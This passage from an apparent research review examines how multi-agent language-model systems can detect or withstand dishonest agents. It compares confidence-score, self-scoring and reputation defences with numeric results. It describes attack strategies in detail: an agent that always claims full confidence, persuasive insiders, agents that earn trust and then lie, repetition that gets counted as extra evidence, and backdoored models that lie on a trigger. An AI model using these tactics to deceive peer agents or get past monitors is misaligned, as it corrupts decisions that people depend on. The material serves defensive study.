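| Benign Wrapper | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
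| Chaos Seeding | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

Across the three new attacks, average accuracy fell from 65.0% to 38.8% without a defence but only to 52.7% with confidence scores, which recovered about half of the loss. The scores recovered nearly all of the loss against Slow Drift but only about a quarter against Chaos Seeding, where G-Safeguard did almost as well. Honest agents probably become less certain of their words when they disagree, which would make their scores harder to distinguish from the attacker's.

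On the same questions, the defence also raised the other two models' average accuracy under attack, from 68.1% to 74.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 64.5% to 71.9% for GPT-4o-mini. These main results don't separate the effect of blocking from the effect of labelling. All three models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for the much stronger models in use in late 2026.

### Why the signal fades

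In the first round, only the attacker argues for the false answer. Honest agents then read its message, and some repeat its arguments or try to reconcile them with their own. Their messages become as uncertain as the attacker's, so the scores no longer show which agent introduced the false answer.

Zhang, Zheng and Chen measured how well the scores separated attackers from honest agents in each round. The figures appear to be AUROC values. An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest agent, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are averages for the three new attacks:

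| Round | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Blocking slows the decline because fewer honest agents read the false content. The controller therefore has to act early, when it has seen only one message from each agent. Waiting can destroy the evidence among language-model agents, whereas robots that judge each other by radio signals can wait because an attacker's messages don't change the direction of an honest robot's signal.

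The signal also fades faster when each agent has more neighbours. In the next table, each possible link in a sparse network with 10% of links had a 10% chance of existing.

| Network | First round in which the signal fell below a set level | Attack success in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 10% of links | 3 | 16% |
| Chain | 3 | 18% |
| Star | 2 | 22% |
| Sparse, 50% of links | 2 | 28% |
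| Sparse, 90% of links | 1 | 41% |
| Fully connected | 1 | 48% |

A sparse network has an advantage partly because the attacker reaches fewer agents. The ranking resembles the one Lun and colleagues found for altered messages, whereas He and colleagues found a nearly opposite ranking.

Sparse networks can also be slow to pass on correct information. Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *6G Reasoning Agent Societies*, simulated agents that repeatedly adjust their estimates towards those of their neighbours. At 10 milliseconds per round, a chain of 13 agents took more than a second to agree. Networks with few links per agent but short paths between all agents took at most 0.4 seconds, even with 196 agents.

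### One report counted three times

A score for each message can't show whether several messages rest on the same evidence. Chergui and colleagues give an example with two agents that monitor a mobile-phone network. The first has no data on user traffic but rates it 70 out of 100. The second has data that suggests a rating of about 35, but reports 52 after reading the first agent's message. A check of the second agent alone accepts the 52 because that agent has traffic data.

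The team measured this effect with five agents running Mistral 7B. It compared their messages with what the same model would have written from each agent's own data alone. The total difference has two parts:

total difference = sum of the differences for each agent + dependence between the messages.

Checking messages one at a time misses the second part. Even when the agents did not communicate, this part made up 10% of the total, because they all used one shared measurement. Its share rose to 13% in a chain and 23% in a fully connected group. The fully connected group also had the highest trust scores, even though the scores missed the most there.

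Suppose three agents each relay the same sensor's "fire" report, which has a likelihood ratio of 9, to the fire panel in their own words. If the panel treats the three messages as independent, it multiplies the odds of a fire by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 instead of 9. With a prior chance of 1%, its estimate rises to 88% instead of 8.3%. Authentication doesn't prevent this error, because each message has a valid signature from a different real agent.

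Reports can also be partly dependent, for example if three agents read the same blurred gauge and each sometimes misreads it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, model this with a source that may be wrong and reports that may each garble it. Applying their model to three "fire" reports that are each right 90% of the time gives:

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Correct likelihood ratio for all three | Chance of fire |
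|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 729 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 14 | 12% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 9 | 8.3% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the extra evidence. Lin and colleagues point out that agents that talk to each other generally stop being independent, so the first row will rarely apply to them. In simulations in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), estimates based on an assumption of independence got rapidly worse as more agents repeated the same piece of evidence.

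### How language models count copies

Many language models make the same mistake as the panel. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on false claims about invented people, supported by made-up news reports. With one report, phi4 accepted 21% of the claims and Llama 3.2 accepted 6%. With three identical copies from different outlets, phi4 accepted 90% and Llama 3.2 accepted 71%. A note saying that all the copies came from one source made no clear difference to either model, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero.

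The senders' names also affected how many claims the models accepted. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. An accurate sender field can therefore make repetition more persuasive if the receiver treats different names as independent evidence.

Searching for similar text catches only some copies. Metales and colleagues built a detector that linked 92% of lightly edited news articles to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Agents usually put information in their own words, so their messages are more like the rewritten articles.

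Some current models handle dependence between reports very well when they are told about it. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and stated exactly how strongly the errors were linked. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 5,949 of 5,952 answers. Smaller models did worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three fully dependent reports the weight of about 2.9 independent ones, and Gemma-3-27B gave them the weight of about 5.5.

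An instruction to count each source once improved Haiku's answers when the reports were fully dependent. When the errors were independent, it made the answers of Haiku, Opus and Sol worse, because those answers left out real evidence. For the fire panel, this would mean using a ratio of 9 instead of the correct 729.

Agents rarely know how strongly their reports depend on each other. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. Lin and colleagues test whether an agent would have voted differently without its neighbours' messages, and give less weight to votes that would have changed. The method in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) is to look for agents that make the same errors, such as those built on the same model,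 and count each such group as roughly one vote.

### Whose probabilities the controller sees

Zhang, Zheng and Chen ran both the attackers and the honest agents. They read the probabilities directly from the two open models and got GPT-4o-mini's from OpenAI's service. The controller therefore had the true probabilities behind every message.

An agent that belongs to another company may send only text, without the word probabilities. Yoffe and colleagues note that closed models may not make these available. If the controller asks the sender for the probabilities, an attacker can make them up, and the score becomes another claim by the sender. The controller could instead run the text through its own model, but this would only measure how predictable the text is to that model.

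Genuine probabilities can also mislead. If an attacker gives a compromised agent a finished message and tells it to copy every word, the model should assign each token a probability close to 1, and the message would score near the maximum regardless of its content. The attacker could also write twenty versions of a lie and send the one with the highest score. The three attacks in the study were designed to get past embedding detectors and used neither method.

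Other research suggests that lies don't reliably lower a model's word probabilities. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used the average probability of the chosen tokens, a simpler measure than the one above. When models deceived without being told to, this measure had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.75. Instructions to give false answers lowered GPT-OSS-20B's word probabilities, but on one set of questions they raised Qwen3-32B's.

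Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a hidden trigger appeared. One version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose trigger was a woman's name, had an average token probability of 0.896 for false answers and 0.890 for true ones, so the measure did not distinguish them. It worked on the other five trained versions in the comparison, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.98.

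Lies may be much harder to detect in models trained to lie than in models instructed to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers to follow-up questions. The detectors' median accuracy was 81% to 85% on models instructed to lie, but only 50% to 65% on models trained to lie, where guessing would score 50%. Zhang, Zheng and Chen used ordinary models instructed to mislead as their attackers, so their results may overstate how well confidence scores would work against an agent trained to deceive.

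## Self-reported confidence and an agent that always claims certainty

A receiver that cannot see a model's word probabilities can ask the sending agent how confident it is. The agent writes a number next to its answer, such as "Answer: 12, Confidence: 0.95". This works with any model, including one that another company runs, but nothing prevents the sender from making the number up.

### Why stated confidence can help

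Agents that debate a question over several rounds without confidence values may achieve little. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, using a simple model that builds on a 2025 result by Choi and colleagues.

Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief in the correct answer, p, is that answer's share of the total, and this is also the chance that the agent gives it. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave it. If an agent's counts add up to A and there are N identical agents, an average of pN agents answer correctly, so the expected share after the round is

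(pA + pN) / (A + N) = p.

Some groups move towards the right answer and others move away from it, but on average the debate changes nothing.

The result is different if each answer adds its stated confidence to the count instead of one. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the correct answer then rises on average, provided that more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Suppose an agent has a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. In the next round, three agents give the right answer and two give the wrong one:

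| Confidence of the three that are right | Confidence of the two that are wrong | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | Not used | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 63.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 57.4% |

The last row breaks the condition, and the debate moves the agent away from the truth.

Models tend to overstate their confidence, so Zhu and colleagues trained their agents to state calibrated confidence and to use each other's. Five copies of Qwen-2.5-7B then answered 76.9% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 72.7% after an ordinary debate. A majority vote without debate got 76.4%, so the confidence values mostly recovered the accuracy that ordinary debate had lost.

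In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) found a clearer gain without retraining the models. GPT-4o-mini debated with Llama-3.1-70B, and each stated its confidence from 0 to 100. A program then adjusted these values to fit each model's accuracy on separate questions. Accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 73.0% without confidence values to 76.7% with them, while neither model scored above 71.8% alone.

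Stated confidence can also help a system report how sure it is of its final answer. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) convert two agents' confidence values to log-odds and add them if the agents agree, so two agents at 80% give a combined confidence of 94%. The combined confidence was too high because the agents' evidence overlaps, and discounting it corrected much of the error.

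If the agents disagree, the system accepts the answer reported with more confidence. A lying agent that claims 99% confidence therefore overrides an honest agent that reports 80%, and the system reports 96% confidence in the lie. The discount lowers that figure but doesn't change which answer the system accepts. Elahi and colleagues first calibrate each agent on test questions, but an attacker could answer those honestly and lie later.

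### Following the most confident neighbour

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, make confidence the basis of a whole protocol, CP-WBFT, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. It can obtain an agent's confidence in two ways:

- **From a prompt:** The agent states a number from 0 to 1 with its answer. The prompt describes what each part of the scale means.
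- **From inside the model:** A program records the model's internal activity as it writes the answer, and a small classifier estimates from this whether the answer is correct. In tests on school maths, the classifier was right about 85% of the time.

The protocol then has each agent adopt the answer of a more confident neighbour. Next, the group picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. If six agents answer "12" at 0.95 and one answers "15" at 0.96, "15" wins.

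Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in which six were "Byzantine". One task was school maths, and the other was telling harmless questions, such as how to choke an opponent in judo, from dangerous ones. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after they used the protocol.

| Task | Network | Confidence from a prompt | Confidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
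| Maths | Fully connected | 70.0% → 90.0% | 14.3% → 100% |
| Maths | Chain | 70.0% → 81.4% | 14.3% → 42.9% |
| Safety | Fully connected | 25.7% → 30.0% | 14.3% → 100% |
| Safety | Tree | 20.0% → 8.6% | 14.3% → 57.1% |

The six faulty agents in these tests were just weaker models. The 3m + 1 bound, which allows only two traitors among seven generals, applies to agents that may lie, so these results do not show that it can be exceeded. In the prompted tests, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the others were GPT-3.5-turbo, and the same instructions asked all seven to assess their confidence honestly. On maths, the group started at 70% accuracy, so the faulty agents were right at least 65% of the time.

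Each task also had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. In the tests that used information from inside the models, the starting accuracy was exactly one in seven, as it would be if only the stronger model answered correctly. The protocol can therefore find one competent agent among six others that make honest mistakes, at least on questions like these. The tests did not measure how it handles an agent that misstates its confidence on purpose.

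### One agent that always claims 1.0

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested a dishonest agent that always claims a confidence of 1.0 and sends an answer that a weak model gave to a different question. Their main tests combined this agent with four strong honest agents and two weak honest ones. They compared the prompted version of CP-WBFT with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which ignores the senders' confidence values.

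The table shows average accuracy before and after the agents communicated in a fully connected network. The averages include the liar, which is always wrong, so the highest possible score with one liar is 85.7%.

| Questions | Strong model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| Maths | GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
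| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25, with three liars | GPT-5.6-sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

On the commonsense questions, the six honest agents were right about 80% of the time before they communicated and 17% of the time after CP-WBFT. One false confidence score did more damage than the six weak models in the earlier tests.

The first two rows come from small samples of 30 commonsense questions and 100 maths problems. Their models date from 2023 to 2025, and the weak agents are GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. A change of a few percentage points could be chance, but a fall from 69.0% to 14.3% is far too large for that. The other rows use complete benchmarks, and the last uses a much newer model.

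Under CP-WBFT, an agent adopts a neighbour's answer only if that neighbour reports higher confidence than its own. An honest agent could therefore protect its answer by claiming a confidence of 1.0 too. If every agent did this, the confidence field would no longer help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

A lying agent would find it harder to fake certainty if the receiver read confidence from inside the agent's model. But the receiver would need trustworthy access to that model, as it would to use word probabilities.

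### How a receiver can score the answer itself

In SAC, each agent uses its own model to judge the answers it receives. Suppose five agents are calculating 17 × 24, and the designer has allowed for up to two unreliable neighbours per agent, written F = 2. Agent A's answer is 408. Its model checks this and gives it a score of 0.90. One round then works as follows:

1. The agents exchange answers.
2. A's model solves the problem again and scores each neighbour's answer from 0 to 1.
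3. A looks for answers that score below its own 0.90 and drops up to F of them, starting with the lowest.
4. A's model reads the remaining answers with their scores and revises its own answer or keeps it.

| Neighbour | Answer | Confidence it states | A's score | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 408 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Keeps it |
| C | 408 | 0.70 | 0.85 | Keeps it |
| D | 398 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Drops it |
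| E, the liar | 12 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Drops it |

A keeps 408. Under CP-WBFT, it would have switched to 12.

With F = 3, A would also have dropped C's correct answer because it scored slightly below A's own, and with F = 1, A would have kept D's wrong answer.

The method also depends on the receiver's judgement. If D is sure of its wrong answer, 398, and gives the correct answer, 408, a score of only 0.30, it will probably keep 398 even though three neighbours have the correct answer. Lee and colleagues identify this overconfidence as a key way the method can fail.

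An agent that may drop F neighbours needs at least F + 1 to be sure of having an answer left to read, but even that may be too few to keep the network connected. Suppose six agents form a ring, each linked to two neighbours, with F = 1. If you divide the ring into two halves of three, no agent has more than one neighbour in the other half. The agents at the edges of the halves could all drop that neighbour, and then no information would pass between the halves.

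So Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. A fully connected network with at least 2F + 1 agents meets this condition. Seven agents are therefore enough for F = 3, which covered the liar and the two weak agents in the main tests. The condition keeps information flowing, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents agree or are right.

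SAC is also expensive. With n agents and T rounds, it takes

n(1 + 2T)

model calls: one per agent for the first answer, then one for scoring and one for revising in each round. Lee and colleagues used seven agents and six rounds, which comes to 91 calls per question instead of the seven needed for each agent to answer once. An agent scores all its neighbours in one call, so more links don't add calls, but they do make the prompts longer.

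The extra calls don't always improve accuracy. In the HMMT-25 test, the four honest agents solved every problem before they communicated but only 93% of them afterwards. On MATH-500, however, SAC raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the strong agents' from 68% to 72%.

### A liar that argues its case

An answer to a different question is easy to reject once the receiver reads it. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, tested a harder opponent, an insider trained to argue convincingly for a particular wrong answer. It debated multiple-choice questions with three honest agents that ran on Qwen3.5-9B. The honest agents' accuracy was as follows:

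| Defence | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| W-MSR, an older filter designed for numbers | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Retrained honest agents | 71.3% | 68.8% |

SAC recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. A receiver persuaded by an argument may also give it a high score, so the scoring step can have the same weakness it is meant to correct.

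The most successful defence changed the honest agents instead of filtering messages. Ju and colleagues trained them on examples of the attack to prefer the answers they would have given without it. The retrained agents also resisted another team's persuasive model, and their accuracy was 68.1% instead of 42.8%. But the insider could not adapt to any of the defences, so a determined attacker might do better against all of them.

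### Reports the receiver cannot check

SAC is designed for questions whose answers an agent can verify. A model can recompute 17 × 24, but it can't tell by reasoning alone whether corridor B is on fire. If it gives true and false reports from the corridor the same score, the score has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Scoring reports by plausibility could be worse than not scoring them at all. Suppose an agent on another floor knows that the chance of a fire is usually 1%, so it might give "no fire" a score of 0.99 and "fire" a score of 0.01. When a fire starts near sensor 3, that sensor correctly reports it, while the others, farther away, still report "no fire". With F = 1, the agent may drop the only correct report. An attacker that wanted to hide the fire would also report "no fire" and get a score of 0.99.

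Sending someone to look would settle the matter, but it takes time and resources. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026) studies teams of robots that can recheck only some of each other's records. An attacker that wants to avoid detection has a limited budget for lying, and each false record uses up that budget in proportion to the chance that another robot will check it. A lie about a place that has a 1% chance of being checked therefore uses one-fiftieth as much of the budget as the same lie about a place that has a 50% chance. The chance of a check depends on how many neighbours the attacker has, how much capacity those neighbours have left after their own work, and how they choose what to recheck.

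### Weights based on a sender's record

Someone often learns later whether a report was true, even if the receiver couldn't check it at the time. For example, the fire panel's operators will soon know whether corridor B was burning. The receiver can use such outcomes to decide how much weight to give the sender's next report, without asking the sender for a confidence value.

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) does this with one score per agent, which the system updates after every question. A more recent method from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, also considers how similar the past cases are. The receiver finds earlier debates that resemble the current one and calculates

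confidence in the sender = Σ (similarity × correctness) / Σ similarity.

Similarity measures how closely the sender's current answer matches its answer in each past debate. Correctness is 1 if the past answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the receiver finds two correct answers with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, and a wrong one with a similarity of 0.8, the result is (0.9 + 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.6. The method labels an answer "high confidence" above 0.55 and "low confidence" below 0.45, and adds no label in between.

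With three agents running Qwen2.5-7B, the full method averaged 60.7% accuracy on four sets of questions, compared with 57.1% for ordinary debate. Without the confidence labels, it averaged 58.5%, so the labels accounted for some of the gain and access to past debates for the rest. Jin and colleagues did not test agents that lie. Their method also requires a record of which past answers were correct, and it doesn't update its memory while in use.

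A record is useful only if the receiver can tell that the sender is the agent that earned it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that each agent keeps the same identity from task to task. Otherwise, an agent with a bad record could return under a new name. Giving newcomers little weight would make this less useful, but it would also reduce the influence of honest newcomers. Cars that change pseudonyms couldn't use a system that requires a persistent identity.

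Stable identities don't stop an agent from earning trust to abuse it later. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which ten agents look for the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven correctly answer (3, −1). Three malicious agents with excellent records answer (3, 1), and they win the vote if their combined weight exceeds that of the other seven.

The difference in records need not be extreme. Suppose the three agents have been right 95% of the time and the seven 70% of the time. If there are only two possible answers and the receiver treats each agent's past accuracy as its current reliability, the likelihood ratios are 19 for each of the three and 7/3 for each of the seven. Multiplying them gives 19³ = 6,859 for the wrong answer and (7/3)⁷ ≈ 377 for the right one, so the receiver would favour the wrong answer by about 18 to 1.

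As with the Brier score, one lie hardly damages a long record. Suppose a receiver uses the taxi planner's starting points but adds a full point for every outcome. After 98 true reports, an agent's estimated reliability is 99 out of 100. One lie lowers it to 99 out of 101, or about 98%, and the estimate falls below 90% only after 11 lies.

*DART* (2026) simulated agents that behaved honestly for 29 rounds and then began to corrupt their work. One of them corrupted 60% of its tasks, and the system took 20 rounds to isolate it. While the attacks lasted, the group's success rate fell from 100% to 87.6%.

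MiniRep tries to catch the change sooner by checking each new answer before counting it. It compares the answer with the others, has a small language model assess it and looks for signs of manipulation. A bad result lowers the agent's weight immediately, whatever its record. The system also limits the total weight of agents that run on the same model.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 problems from each of three fields. On maths, MiniRep averaged 62.0% under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. Its lead was almost the same without an attack, 66.8% to 59.3%, so spotting ordinary mistakes probably accounted for much of the benefit.

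The results were closer when the attackers first built up a good record. In eight such tests on programming problems, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once. Its winning margins were one to three percentage points.

Maths and programming suit this approach because a model can assess the answer from the question alone. If a trusted sensor falsely reports a fire in a distant corridor, MiniRep can compare the report with those of other sensors, but if none of them covers that corridor, it has little evidence except the record the attacker has built.
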